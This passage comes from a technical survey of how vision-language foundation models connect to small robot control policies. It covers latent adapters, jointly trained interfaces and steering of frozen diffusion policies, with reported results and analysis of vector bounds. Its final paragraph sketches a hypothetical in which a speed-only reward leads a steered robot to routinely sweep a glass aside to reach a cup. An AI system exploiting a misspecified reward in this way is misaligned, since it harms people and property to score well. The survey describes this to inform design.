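Here $h$ is the rest of the frozen policy, from the 256-unit layer to the wheel speeds. The first term is an InfoNCE loss. It rescales all the vectors to the same length and is lower when $\hat z$ is closer in direction to its own $z$ than to vectors from other moments. The second term is the squared error between $\hat z$ and $z$, and the third compares the wheel speeds that the two vectors produce.

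The third term is there because equal errors in $z$ can have very unequal effects. Suppose a wheel's speed is $0.7z_1 + 0.001z_2$. An error of 1 in $z_1$ changes the speed by 0.7, and the same error in $z_2$ changes it by 0.001, yet both add the same amount to the squared error in $z$. The action term is 0.49 for the first error and 0.000001 for the second, so the adapter learns mainly to reduce errors in the coordinate that affects the speed more.

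The main comparison was with direct cloning, in which a network of similar design learned to output the recorded wheel speeds from images and instructions, without the frozen policy. In a second simulated room with a new layout and some unfamiliar kinds of object, LCLA succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time and direct cloning 49.3 per cent. On a real TurtleBot, with no further training, LCLA succeeded in 58 of 82 trials (70.7 per cent) and direct cloning in 33 of 82 (40.2 per cent). LeLaN, a model trained specifically for navigation, succeeded in about 50 of 82. Chance could explain LCLA's lead over LeLaN, but not its lead over direct cloning.

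It is less clear that LCLA's advantage comes from matching the vector. In the training room, LCLA scored 90.4 per cent with all three terms, 57.0 with squared error and the action term, 51.0 with squared error and the contrastive term, and 49.0 with squared error alone. Direct cloning scored 60.1 per cent there, higher than every version of vector matching except the full one. Adding the action term alone gained 8 points and adding the contrastive term alone gained 2, while adding both gained 41. Subedi and colleagues call the terms complementary but don't test why adding both helps so much more than adding either one.

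Training the policy first makes it reusable. Subedi and colleagues trained separate adapters for three vision-language models and ran them all with the same frozen policy. In the second room, CLIP reached 62.5 per cent, SigLIP 77.1 and SigLIP2 80.5. The frozen policy also limits how well the finished system can perform in practice. When they started from a weaker expert that succeeded 79.0 per cent of the time, the finished system also scored 79.0 per cent.

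### What LCLA's vector contains

Subedi and colleagues also trained adapters for the policy's other two hidden layers. Success in the second room was 46.1 per cent with the 512-unit layer and 47.0 per cent with the 128-unit layer, compared with 80.5 per cent with the 256-unit layer between them. The layers differ in depth as well as width, so this doesn't show that 256 is the right size for an interface. The 512-unit layer has three frozen weight matrices between the vector and the wheels, while the 128-unit layer has one. To separate the effects of width and depth, someone would have to train several policies with different widths at the same depth. The researchers suggest that a middle layer discards irrelevant detail while keeping what matters for control, but they describe this explanation as post hoc.

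They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a vector, to test what the vectors contained. A probe could recover the goal's position almost perfectly from the policy's own $z$, but could recover almost nothing about the goal's position or distance, or about the nearest obstacle, from the adapter's $\hat z$. Even so, the frozen policy steered in the same direction with both vectors 84.3 per cent of the time. The adapter seems to have learned vectors that make the policy steer about right without learning what the policy's own vectors represent. A monitoring tool built to read the goal's position from the policy's vectors would therefore fail on the adapter's vectors, which are the ones the robot uses.

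Subedi and colleagues report no bound on $z$ and don't name the activation function of the layer that produces it. They state a limit only for the wheel speeds, from −1 to 1. They put the Lipschitz constant $K$ of the layers after the interface at 0.77 or less, which they take as a sign that the policy doesn't amplify errors much.

In 256 dimensions, though, a constant of 0.77 guarantees very little. If the vector were confined to the box $[-1,1]^{256}$, the limit on the change in the action would be

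$$2K\sqrt{d} = 2 \times 0.77 \times 16 \approx 24.6$$

while two pairs of wheel speeds can never be more than $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$ apart. The box would have to shrink to about ±0.11 before the guarantee ruled anything out.

More direct evidence comes from a test in which Subedi and colleagues added random noise to every coordinate of the policy's own vector. Success stayed at 100 per cent when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, then fell to 88 per cent at 2 and 75.5 per cent at 3. The policy clearly tolerates some random noise, but it's hard to judge how much without knowing how widely the coordinates normally vary. Noise of 1 is severe if they vary by 0.5 and trivial if they vary by 50. An adapter's mistakes are also likely to persist from one image to the next, whereas new noise at every step would partly cancel out over the 30 steps in each second.

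To get the bound that FEARL's proof method requires, a designer would do best to put tanh at the chosen layer before training the policy. The policy would then learn to work with bounded vectors, and the adapter could also end in tanh. Adding tanh after freezing the policy would change the vectors that reach its later layers, which could no longer adjust.

### Settling on a vocabulary first

A humanoid that walks, turns, reaches and sits needs a richer set of commands from the large model than a navigation policy, which needs little more than a direction to travel. *LeVERB* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds this set before training the controller that follows the commands. Each command is a vector of 256 numbers, called a "latent verb". The large part of LeVERB produces a new vector 10 times a second, and a small controller running at 50 Hz uses each vector for five steps.

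The training data came from recordings of human motion adapted to the robot's body. A simulator replayed 154 of these motions in rooms with randomly changed furniture, colours and cameras, which gave 17.1 hours of realistic video with matching instructions. Another 460 motions had text but no video. During the replay the robot moved through the recorded poses directly, so it did not have to balance.

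The large part learns from these recordings without outputting motor commands. It receives the images and instruction and predicts a mean $\mu_\rho$ and spread $\sigma_\rho$ for each coordinate of the vector. During training, a second network, the kinematics encoder, receives the robot's true future poses and outputs a correction $\mu_E$ to the mean and its own spread $\sigma_E$. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the future poses from the current pose and a vector drawn from the distribution with mean $\mu_\rho + \mu_E$ and spread $\sigma_E$. The correction carries the details of a movement that an instruction like "sit on the green chair" doesn't specify, so the large part can learn the general intention.

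The loss has a term for errors in the reconstructed poses and a KL term that keeps the corrected distribution close to the large part's own. It also has a small adversarial term, which pushes the large part to produce similar vectors whether or not an image accompanies the text. For each coordinate, the KL term is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_\rho}{\sigma_E} + \frac{\sigma_E^2 + \mu_E^2}{2\sigma_\rho^2} - \frac12$$

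Both distributions in this KL penalty are centred on $\mu_\rho$ apart from the correction, so $\mu_\rho$ drops out of the formula. The large part can therefore produce vectors of any length without increasing the penalty, whereas a KL penalty towards the standard normal distribution would discourage large values. LeVERB's regularisation does not bound its vocabulary, even softly.

Xue and colleagues froze the finished vocabulary and then trained the controller in two steps. First they used PPO to train several teacher policies to follow the recorded motions. The teachers receive the next pose of the motion directly and have no access to images, text or latent verbs. The researchers then trained one student by DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which the student acts and learns what the teacher would have done in the situations it reaches. The student receives its body readings and a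 latent verb. The teachers learned from reward, and the network that receives $z$ learned by copying them, although the paper describes this controller as learned by reinforcement.

LeVERB succeeded in 58.5 per cent of 200 simulated trials, 20 in each of ten categories. It averaged 97 per cent in the three categories that need only text, such as sitting and walking on command, and 42 per cent in the seven that need vision. It walked to a chair, turned round and sat down successfully in one of 20 attempts.

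Xue and colleagues say that LeVERB outperforms a naive hierarchical model by a factor of 7.8, based on scores of 58.5 and 7.5 per cent. The naive model is a version of LeVERB in which neither part draws random samples during training. Another variant, which lacks only the kinematics encoder, scored 53.0 per cent, too close to the full system's score to distinguish the two with 200 trials. The 7.8-fold figure therefore measures the value of sampling within this design and is little guide to how LeVERB would compare with an independent system.

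Sampling matters during training, even though the finished robot always uses the mean vector. In a variant with the same vocabulary, where the student trained only on the mean vector for each moment, success fell from 58.5 to 6.5 per cent. Xue and colleagues explain that the same words and scene can match several movements, which a single mean vector doesn't capture. Sampling probably also widened the policy's support, the set of vectors it was trained on and can be expected to handle. A new room produces a mean slightly different from any in the training data, and a student trained only on exact means has had no practice with it.

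The real-robot test was narrower than the simulated one. The researchers ran LeVERB in simulation, recorded the latent verbs it produced, and replayed them to the controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot walked to a chair and sat down. This shows that the controller can execute latent verbs on real hardware, but it doesn't test the large part on real images, because no camera input affected the latent verbs during the replay.

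### Training both parts together

In LCLA and LeVERB, one side of the interface stays fixed while the other learns. LCLA's action error adjusts the adapter but leaves the policy and the vision-language model unchanged, and LeVERB's controller learns from a fixed vocabulary. Joint training instead sends the control error back through the vector while the policy is still learning, so both sides adapt to each other. This is difficult at the start because the large part's vectors are still meaningless. The policy may learn to ignore them or rely on accidental patterns in them, and its errors then push the large part's training in unhelpful directions.

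*DIAL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this with a separate warm-up. Its large model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives the current image and an instruction, and predicts the features that its own vision encoder would compute from the image 16 steps later, so it doesn't have to generate the image itself. The interface $x$ consists of 64 feature vectors, one for each patch of the image, and the paper states no bound on them. The small policy receives these vectors and the features of the current image, and works out the actions that lead from the current scene to the predicted one.

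Two losses govern the training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} = \lVert x - e(o_{t+16}) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

Here $e$ is the vision encoder and $o_{t+16}$ is the image 16 steps ahead. During the warm-up, the large model learns only to predict future features, while the policy trains on the true features from the recording. This keeps each part's early errors from disrupting the other's training. In the second half of training, the policy receives the large model's predictions, and gradients from both the policy's action error and the prediction loss update the large model. The vision encoder stays frozen throughout. The policy learns only from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

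On a real humanoid, leaving out the warm-up cut average success from 77.5 to 57.5 per cent on familiar tasks and from 58.3 to 30.0 per cent on unfamiliar ones. This is decent evidence that the order of training matters. The evidence for the joint stage is weaker, because Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a version that stops after the warm-up.

Their simulated tests, with 100 demonstrations per task, suggest that adding a task of predicting the future helped more than either joint training by itself or DIAL's particular interface. A conventional design with the same large model frozen succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time. Letting the action error train the large model raised this to 30.6 per cent. Adding the prediction task brought it to between 47 and 52 per cent, depending on the variant, and the full DIAL design reached 58.3 per cent.

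Using the same features in both parts also helped. When the target features and the policy's own view came from DINOv2, a different vision encoder, success fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent. The large model then had to translate from the features it received to those it predicted.

### Joining two networks that already work

Designers often start with a foundation model and a robot policy that others have already trained. The policy was trained on its own kind of input, usually embeddings from a text encoder, which the new vector has to replace. Cui and colleagues studied this case in OpenHelix, where the small policy was a pretrained diffusion model trained to follow embeddings from CLIP's text encoder.

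The system completed an average of 3.53 of five instructions when it started from a pretrained policy, compared with 2.85 when the same policy was trained from scratch. But with the pretrained policy, the researchers had to train the projector, the layer that converts the large model's output to the policy's format, before changing the other parts. Without this step, the system completed no instructions, whether they froze the large model, fine-tuned it or trained only its added marker. A policy trained from scratch didn't need the step, presumably because it hadn't already learned to use inputs that differed from the random projector's output. In the final OpenHelix, this preliminary stage took 2,000 of 100,000 training steps.

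Cui and colleagues then varied how much of the large model could change, with and without a loss that pulls the vector towards CLIP's embedding of the instruction. This loss, taken from an earlier dual system called Latent Codes as Bridges, keeps the vector close to the kind of input the policy can already use. The table gives the average number of instructions completed out of five, over 100 attempts.

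| What training changes in the large model | CLIP loss | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | 3.30 | 1.46 |
| Nothing | no | 3.33 | not reported |
| Its weights | yes | 3.53 | 1.74 |
| Its weights | no | 3.13 | not reported |
| One added marker | yes | 3.28 | 2.09 |
| One added marker | no | 3.45 | 2.13 |

Removing the anchor hurt performance most when the large model's weights could change. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the policy, whose learned links between instruction and scene stop working when the vectors move. When training could change only one marker, the anchor made little difference. That version also performed best on reworded instructions, which is consistent with the view that fine-tuning reduces the large model's general language ability.

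Differences of 0.2 in this table could easily be noise. The version with one marker and no CLIP loss scored 3.45 on these 100 attempts, but a comparable version scored 3.30 on the full set of 1,000. The drop from about 2.1 to 1.46 on reworded instructions is more convincing.

### How much the policy uses the vector

A system can succeed even when its policy uses very little information from the large model. Over 1,000 attempts with standard instructions, the OpenHelix policy completed 3.27 instructions on average with its original text encoder, and 3.30 with a vector from the 7-billion-parameter model instead. The large model helped more with reworded instructions, raising the average from 1.42 to 1.72, and to 2.26 after Cui and colleagues added the task of predicting actions from the vector.

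One of their checks is hard to interpret. When they removed the images from the large model and left only the text, the score fell from 3.45 to 1.77, and they conclude that the model had been using its visual input. But removing the images may have made the vector a poor match for the policy, as well as less informative about the scene. The text-only version did much worse than the policy with its original text encoder, which also uses no images for the instruction. They had also found that the vector varied little as the scene changed, and that it stayed closer to the word "right" than to "left" even while a block slid to the left.

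A policy can rely on its other inputs instead of the vector. LeVERB's controller did worse when Xue and colleagues gave it a history of its own observations. They suspect that it predicted its next movement from the last few and made too little use of the latent verb. Chen and colleagues found a slight drop, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, when they gave the policy in one of DIAL's rivals a separate camera input. Removing other inputs could make a policy rely on the vector, but a robot needs quick feedback to keep its balance or correct its grip. DIAL lets the policy see the present and makes the vector describe the future, so the policy needs both.

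The connection can also run through many points. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of joining a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to a 12-layer policy in *VLANeXt Family*. A loose connection keeps the two networks separate and passes only the vision-language model's output to the policy. A tight connection links them layer by layer. A soft connection also links them layer by layer, but through learned queries that act as a buffer. The researchers trained all three by imitation on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and tested them on LIBERO-plus, which alters the scenes and instructions. The table shows success rates in per cent, and the columns on the right cover four of the seven kinds of alteration.

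| Connection | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Reworded instruction | Robot's starting pose | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90.0 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 42.0 | 27.9 | 83.6 |
| Tight | 90.0 | 55.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 25.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft | 91.8 | 56.2 | 89.2 | 58.3 | 19.9 | 72.5 |

Wu and colleagues adopted the soft connection, but its overall lead is small and it did worst on noise and layout. For comparison, replacing the large model with a 4-billion-parameter version raised the LIBERO-plus score from 53.7 to 64.8 per cent with the loose connection unchanged. Passing all the information through one place, where a bound can apply, seems to lower the score by about two points in this setting. The experiment didn't include a bound, though, and the loose connection used 16 output tokens rather than one short vector.

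### Drift of meaning

Joint training has a side effect that success rates don't show. The action loss depends only on what the two parts do together, so many different vocabularies are equally good. Suppose the policy's first layer multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W$. Take any invertible matrix $M$, let the large part send $Mz$ instead of $z$, and change the policy's weights from $W$ to $WM^{-1}$:

$$(WM^{-1})(Mz) = Wz$$

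Every action stays the same, and so does the loss. Nothing in the training objective favours the old vocabulary over the new one.

In the cup example, a first coordinate of 0.8 might make the robot reach to the left. After further joint training, the same reach might require a mixture of the first and fifth coordinates. The two updated parts work together as well as before, but if an engineer reinstalls last month's small policy, the robot may miss the cup. Training runs that start from different random weights can differ much more, and in another run a first coordinate of 0.8 might make the robot reach to the right.

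A bound removes some of this freedom. With $z$ confined to the box $[-1,1]^d$, a linear change of vocabulary that maps the box exactly onto itself can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. For 16 coordinates that still leaves

$$2^{16} \times 16! \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

equivalent vocabularies. On a sphere, every rotation is allowed and the number is infinite. The numbers stay in their range while their meaning changes.

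To hold the meaning still, a designer can freeze the receiving policy, as in LCLA, or freeze the vocabulary, as in LeVERB. An anchoring loss is a compromise. Let $t$ be the target vector, such as the true future features in DIAL, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the anchor. If the action loss has gradient $g$ with respect to $x$, and $x$ is free to move, training settles where the two pulls cancel:

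$$2\lambda(x - t) + g = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = t - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

The vector moves away from its target in whatever direction improves the actions, and doubling $\lambda$ halves the distance if $g$ stays about the same. DIAL gives the prediction loss and the action loss equal weight. Chen and colleagues say that joint training turns $x$ from a pure visual prediction into a representation suited to action. This is a mild form of drift, which they consider desirable. In their visualizations, the finished system's predictions still resemble the features of the true future scene, so the anchor appears to keep $x$ near its target to some extent. They don't report how far $x$ moved. One way to find out would be to connect the updated large model to the policy saved at the end of the warm-up and measure how much performance falls.

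The evidence that joint training improves performance is mixed. Using the action error to train the large model improved the conventional design that Chen and colleagues tested by nearly 9 points. In OpenHelix, fine-tuning the large model without an anchor gave a slightly lower score than freezing it, while fine-tuning with an anchor gave the highest score on standard instructions. The result probably depends on whether the policy has already learned to use a set of vectors worth preserving.

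A fixed vocabulary also limits what the large model can get the policy to do. LCLA's policy learned from a goal position and a set of obstacles, and its reward was the same for every instruction. If somebody tells the robot to approach the chair quietly, the foundation model may represent "quietly" well, but the policy has never learned a quiet way to drive, so no vector reliably produces one. Cui and colleagues similarly object that the CLIP loss limits the large model to commands the policy already handles, which defeats much of the purpose of adding it. Teaching the robot to drive quietly means retraining the policy, and any adapter built for the old policy may then have to relearn its vectors.

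## Small policies that read or steer a frozen large model

A designer can freeze the foundation model instead of the small policy. A VLA such as π0 can already move a robot fairly well, and retraining its billions of weights by trial and error on a real machine is slow and expensive. Several recent methods therefore train only a small network attached to the frozen model. In some, the small network steers the large model by outputting a vector that changes the large model's actions. In others, the small network reads a vector from inside the large model and uses it to correct the large model's actions.

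### Steering by choosing the noise

Many robot models produce actions by refining random noise. A diffusion policy begins with a vector $w$ whose coordinates come from a standard normal distribution, then adjusts it over several steps until it has become a short run of actions. Flow policies, including π0, work similarly. In the cup example, one random vector might lead the robot to grasp the handle and another the rim. As long as the refinement adds no further randomness, the action is a fixed function of the situation $s$ and the starting noise:

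$$a = G(s, w)$$

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the random draw with a choice. Their method, DSRL, leaves $G$ unchanged and trains a small policy by reinforcement learning to pick $w$. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem has a rule $P$ for what happens next and a reward $r$, and both depend on the robot's action. DSRL defines versions that depend on $w$ instead:

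$$P_W(s' \mid s, w) = P\big(s' \mid s, G(s,w)\big) \qquad\qquad r_W(s, w) = r\big(s, G(s,w)\big)$$

The frozen model becomes part of the steering policy's environment, so almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy. Training doesn't need the large model's weights or gradients, only the ability to send it the vector $w$ and receive the action $a$. In the real-robot tests of π0, the model ran on a remote server while the steering policy trained on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Fully fine-tuning π0 takes about 70 GB.

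The noise vector $w$ that π0 uses is inconveniently long. In the simulated tests it had 1,600 coordinates, because the model planned 50 actions at a time with 32 numbers each. Wagenmaker and colleagues had the small policy choose only 32 numbers, each between $-b$ and $b$, and repeated them for every action in the plan. Values of $b$ between 1 and 3 generally worked well when the robot could practise, and values between 0.5 and 1.5 when it learned only from recorded data. For π0 on a real robot they used 2.5, so the small policy influenced the 3.3-billion-parameter model only through 32 numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The small policy's inputs included a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside π0.

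| Task on a real robot arm | Frozen model alone | With DSRL | Attempts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

The frozen model in the cube task was a small diffusion policy trained on ten demonstrations. A new policy trained by a standard method on the same demonstrations, with a similar amount of practice, never succeeded. The improvement with the spoon could be due to chance, but the other two improvements are too large for that.

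### How reward lengthens the vector

The frozen model learned from normally distributed noise, and nearly all such vectors have a length close to $\sqrt d$. Nothing in the reward keeps the steering policy to that length. Methods like DSRL train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow a choice, and adjust the steering policy towards choices with high estimates. Suppose the estimate is roughly linear in $w$:

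$$Q(s,w) \approx Q_0 + g \cdot w$$

Moving further along $g$ always raises the critic's estimate, so without a limit $w$ keeps growing until it is longer than any vector the critic or the frozen model was trained on. The critic's estimate at that length is an extrapolation, and it stays uncorrected until the robot tries such a vector, which never happens in a system that learns only from recorded data.

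If $w$ has to stay in a box, the linear estimate is highest at a corner, where every coordinate is $b$ or $-b$ and the length is $b\sqrt d$. For 32 numbers and $b = 2.5$, that length is 14.1, whereas vectors of 32 standard normal numbers have lengths of about 5.7, give or take 0.7. The corners have this typical length only when $b = 1$. Each coordinate is plausible by itself, since a standard normal number falls outside ±2.5 about 1.2 per cent of the time, but the chance that all 32 do so is about 1 in $10^{61}$. The box stops $w$ from growing without limit but still allows vectors that the frozen model has never received.

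A frozen model can sometimes handle vectors unlike any in its training. DSRL gave π0 the same 32 numbers several times in a row, which would practically never happen in the random noise π0 was trained on, and π0 still produced useful actions. Designers have to test which vectors a model can handle.

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, ran DSRL on a simulated running robot with a very loose limit that let $w$ reach a length of 100. Over three training runs, they observed that DSRL's vectors grew longer and the robot's performance got worse.

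Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) call this "norm explosion" in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*. Their remedy, LPS, fixes the length of $w$. They train the base policy on noise scaled to the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and scale the steering policy's output to the same sphere, so every $w$ the base policy receives has the length it was trained on. LPS learns from recorded data. Its base policy turns noise into actions in one pass instead of several, which lets the gradient of the critic's estimate backpropagate through it to the steering policy. The gradient updates only the steering policy.

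The table gives success rates in per cent on five groups of five simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. For this comparison, Im and colleagues built a version of DSRL that replaces the original box with the sphere.

| Tasks | LPS without a bound | LPS on the sphere | DSRL on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 0 | 99 | 97 |
| Two cubes | 0 | 64 | 56 |
| Scene | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 14 | 100 | 100 |
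| 4 × 4 puzzle | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Average | 3 | 77 | 75 |

Using the sphere turned almost complete failure into frequent success and mattered much more than the choice between LPS and DSRL. The researchers also tried a box, training the base policy on noise cut off at ±2 and squashing the steering policy's output to the same range with tanh. The box did much worse than the sphere because the steering policy's output often saturated. Saturation can therefore make a vector passed between two networks much less effective, at least when the network that produces it learns from a critic.

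On a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, LPS succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and DSRL in 28. Two base policies without steering succeeded in 25 and 23. If DSRL also used the sphere here, as it did in simulation, LPS probably did better because its gradient is more direct. The base policy in these trials had 114 million parameters, and Im and colleagues leave VLAs to future work.

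### Steering through fewer numbers

Some newer robot models, called world-action models, generate a predicted video of the scene together with the actions. They start from noise for both, and in Cosmos3-Edge, for example, the video noise alone has 506,880 numbers. That is far too many for a small policy to search if it sets each one separately. The noise must also stay closer to its typical length as the dimension rises, because the length of random vectors varies by about 13 per cent with 28 numbers but by only 0.1 per cent with 506,880.

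Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRN*, multiplied ordinary random noise by a constant to measure how much deviation in its length several frozen models tolerate. Cosmos3-Edge failed when the noise was more than 5 per cent too long or too short. DreamZero-14B, another world-action model, kept its success rate with noise from 0.1 to 1.2 times the usual length and failed by 1.5 times, so no single limit suits both models. When the researchers applied DSRL's sampling method to the video noise of Cosmos3-Edge, the vectors had 0.3 per cent of the typical length and the robot never succeeded, even though every vector would have satisfied an upper bound on length.

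In LoRN, the small policy outputs a short list of $r$ numbers, $u$. A random matrix $P$, chosen once and then fixed, converts $u$ to a direction in the full noise space. LoRN mixes this direction with fresh random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$w = \sqrt{1-m^2}\;\varepsilon + m\sqrt{d}\,\frac{Pu}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

The number $m$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the steering. The average squared length is $(1-m^2)d + m^2 d = d$, whatever the small policy outputs. Because $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed, this controls the length very closely but does not strictly bound it.

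It may seem surprising that a few numbers are enough to steer half a million. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all directions would improve the robot's next action by some chosen amount. The matrix gives the small policy access to at least $r$ independent random directions, so the chance that it can reach none of the good ones is at most $(1-p)^r$. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 32$,

$$0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$$

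The full dimension $d$ doesn't appear in the formula. The argument covers one situation at a time and assumes full-strength steering. It shows that a better vector is probably available, but training still has to find it.

LoRN raised the success rate of world-action models by an average of 26.2 percentage points across ten combinations of model and task, compared with 7.1 for DSRL. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer numbers, because LoRN steered the video noise while DSRL steered the action noise, and Liu and colleagues found that these models' actions respond more strongly to the video noise. On policies that generate only actions, including π0, LoRN reached about the same final success rate as DSRL but generally learned faster at the start.

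### Loss of variety

An unsteered policy draws new noise for each sequence of actions, so it might go round an obstacle on the left in one attempt and on the right in the next. Steering for reward tends to remove this variety. Bounding the vectors doesn't prevent this, because the steering policy can still choose the same allowed vector every time.

Simsir and Oguz demonstrated the effect with a point moving on a plane that has four equally rewarding goals. The frozen policy reached all four, but after DSRL training it went to only one. This happened even though they had limited each coordinate of $w$ to ±1.5, well within the range that Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend.

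Their own method, LP-DS, keeps the random noise and adds a learned correction $\Delta$, whose average squared length may not exceed a chosen value $\delta$:

$$w = \varepsilon + \Delta(s,\varepsilon) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta(s,\varepsilon) \rVert^2 \le \delta$$

A penalty enforces the limit. Its weight rises while the corrections are too large and falls once they are small enough. The limit applies to the average, so a single correction can exceed it. As a safeguard, LP-DS also clips the vector in most experiments.

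With $\delta = 0.01$, the point on the plane still went to several goals. At 0.05 it took more direct paths and still reached more than one goal, but at 0.1 it went to only one. In a longer task with several routes around obstacles, $\delta = 0.3$ concentrated the robot on a narrow set of routes. Most of the paper's benchmark results use $\delta = 0.35$, so the settings that earned high rewards may not have preserved much variety. Values from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, though, because $\delta$ limits the total correction regardless of how many coordinates share it. On a simulated hand task, LP-DS did keep a wider spread of actions than DSRL.

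After training in simulation, LP-DS also raised the number of successes on a real arm, from 18 to 33 out of 40 in a pick-and-place task and from 11 to 17 out of 20 in hanging up a mug. Simsir and Oguz compared it only with the frozen policy in these trials, so the results can't show whether limiting the correction helped.

Whether the loss matters depends on the use. A robot that always takes the same route is easier to test, but it has fewer alternatives if something blocks that route and the steering policy never trained on blocked routes.

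### Reading a summary of the large model

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) has the small network compute the final action, whereas steering leaves that to the large model. Its large model is π0.6, a VLA that proposes 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement.

The researchers first use a small set of task demonstrations to train an encoder that compresses the VLA's final-layer embeddings into a single vector, the RL token. A decoder has to reconstruct the embeddings from this vector, so the encoder learns to keep as much of their information as it can. The same demonstrations can also serve to fine-tune the VLA. The researchers then freeze the VLA and the encoder, and the robot practises the task while reinforcement learning trains a critic and a small policy, the actor. The actor receives the RL token, the robot's body readings and the VLA's proposed actions,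 and outputs its own version of those actions. It is trained to produce actions that the critic rates highly, with a penalty for straying from the VLA's proposal. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Xu and colleagues tested this on installing screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables, some of which need sub-millimetre precision. Practice took between a few minutes and a few hours. The success rate on a difficult screw insertion rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and the hardest parts of the tasks ran up to three times faster.

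The reconstruction loss doesn't bound the token's magnitude, but training on reward can't make the token grow the way a steering vector does, because the encoder that produces it is frozen. Reward trains the actor that reads the token. An unusual camera image could still produce a token unlike any the actor was trained on.

It isn't settled whether correcting actions works better than correcting noise. When Simsir and Oguz applied the LP-DS correction to a simulated walking robot's finished actions instead of to the noise, performance soon levelled off at a much lower score. But their version lacked the RL token, and a walking robot needs different corrections from an arm that has to line up a plug.

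A token trained to reconstruct everything in the final layer keeps irrelevant detail along with what the actor needs. In *eRLT*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the RL Token method but tested whether other parts of the VLA were a better source for the token. They used two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate, and measured the success rate averaged over all of training, which is higher when the policy learns faster. Using the best layer instead of the final one raised this average by 2.8 points on the drawer task and 2.5 on the bowl task. Using only the best subset of the final layer's embeddings raised it by 3.9 and 5.8 points, respectively. The best layer and the best subset were different for each task.

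These gains are small given only three training runs, and picking the best of several options exaggerates them. They are much smaller than the 17.89-point gap that *The Layer Mystery of VLA* found between the best and deepest layers. One plausible reason is that the RL Token actor also receives the VLA's proposed actions, so it can do fairly well even with a poor summary.

eRLT adds a few embeddings that collect information at several layers of the frozen VLA, then uses learned weights to combine the results into one vector. The embeddings and weights first train on demonstrations by predicting the expert's actions, then continue to adapt during practice to reduce the critic's errors. On a real robot learning to insert a USB connector, eRLT reached 90 per cent success by the end of training, compared with 50 per cent for the strongest alternative after the same amount of practice.

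Across seven simulated tasks, eRLT scored 23.7 per cent higher than methods that compress a fixed part of the VLA, and 7.1 per cent higher than methods whose small network uses a separate image encoder. If both averages cover the same tasks, the separate encoders did about 15 per cent better than the fixed summaries. A small policy may therefore do better with a modest camera network of its own than with a vector from inside a foundation model. eRLT gains speed, but the meaning of its vector changes during practice and depends on the task, so another controller couldn't rely on it.

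### Staying within the repertoire

Steering can confine the robot to things the large model already does, which is part of its appeal, but only while $w$ stays within the frozen model's support. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that, when learning from recorded data, the steering policy can't select an unfamiliar action because the frozen policy turns any $w$ into an action like those in its training data. They still limit $w$, because a diffusion policy may behave unreliably on noise that was unlikely to occur in training. The failures of unbounded LPS and of Cosmos3-Edge with badly scaled noise support this caution.

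Restricting actions to that support has a drawback. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on DSRL, write in *OGPO* that such methods learn quickly when the frozen policy already covers good actions but struggle to find new behaviour. They propose retraining the whole policy instead and report that this can bring even poor policies close to full success. Retraining also removes any assurance that the policy's actions will stay within its original repertoire. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options to steer, and that they can't tell in advance how much a given policy will improve.

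The restriction applies to each short run of actions, not to what the robot achieves over a whole attempt. In one set of simulated DSRL tests, the frozen policy never completed a task involving several objects, while the steered version completed it 88 per cent of the time. The frozen policy could presumably produce each step, but random noise almost never put the steps in the right order. If a task needs 20 choices in a row and random noise gets each one right a tenth of the time, the whole sequence comes up once in $10^{20}$ attempts, whereas a steering policy can learn to produce it every time. The robot may also reach situations missing from the demonstrations, where the frozen model is unreliable even with ordinary noise.

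The repertoire can also include harmful actions. If a glass stands in front of the cup, the frozen model given random noise might usually reach around it, but once in a thousand attempts sweep the glass aside and get to the cup sooner. If the reward depends only on speed and whether the cup arrives, training will favour the vectors that produce the sweep, and the robot will come to use it routinely. These vectors can all have the typical length and lie well inside the support. DSRL's cube task used a similarly simple reward of 1 if the cube ended up in the bowl and 0 otherwise.

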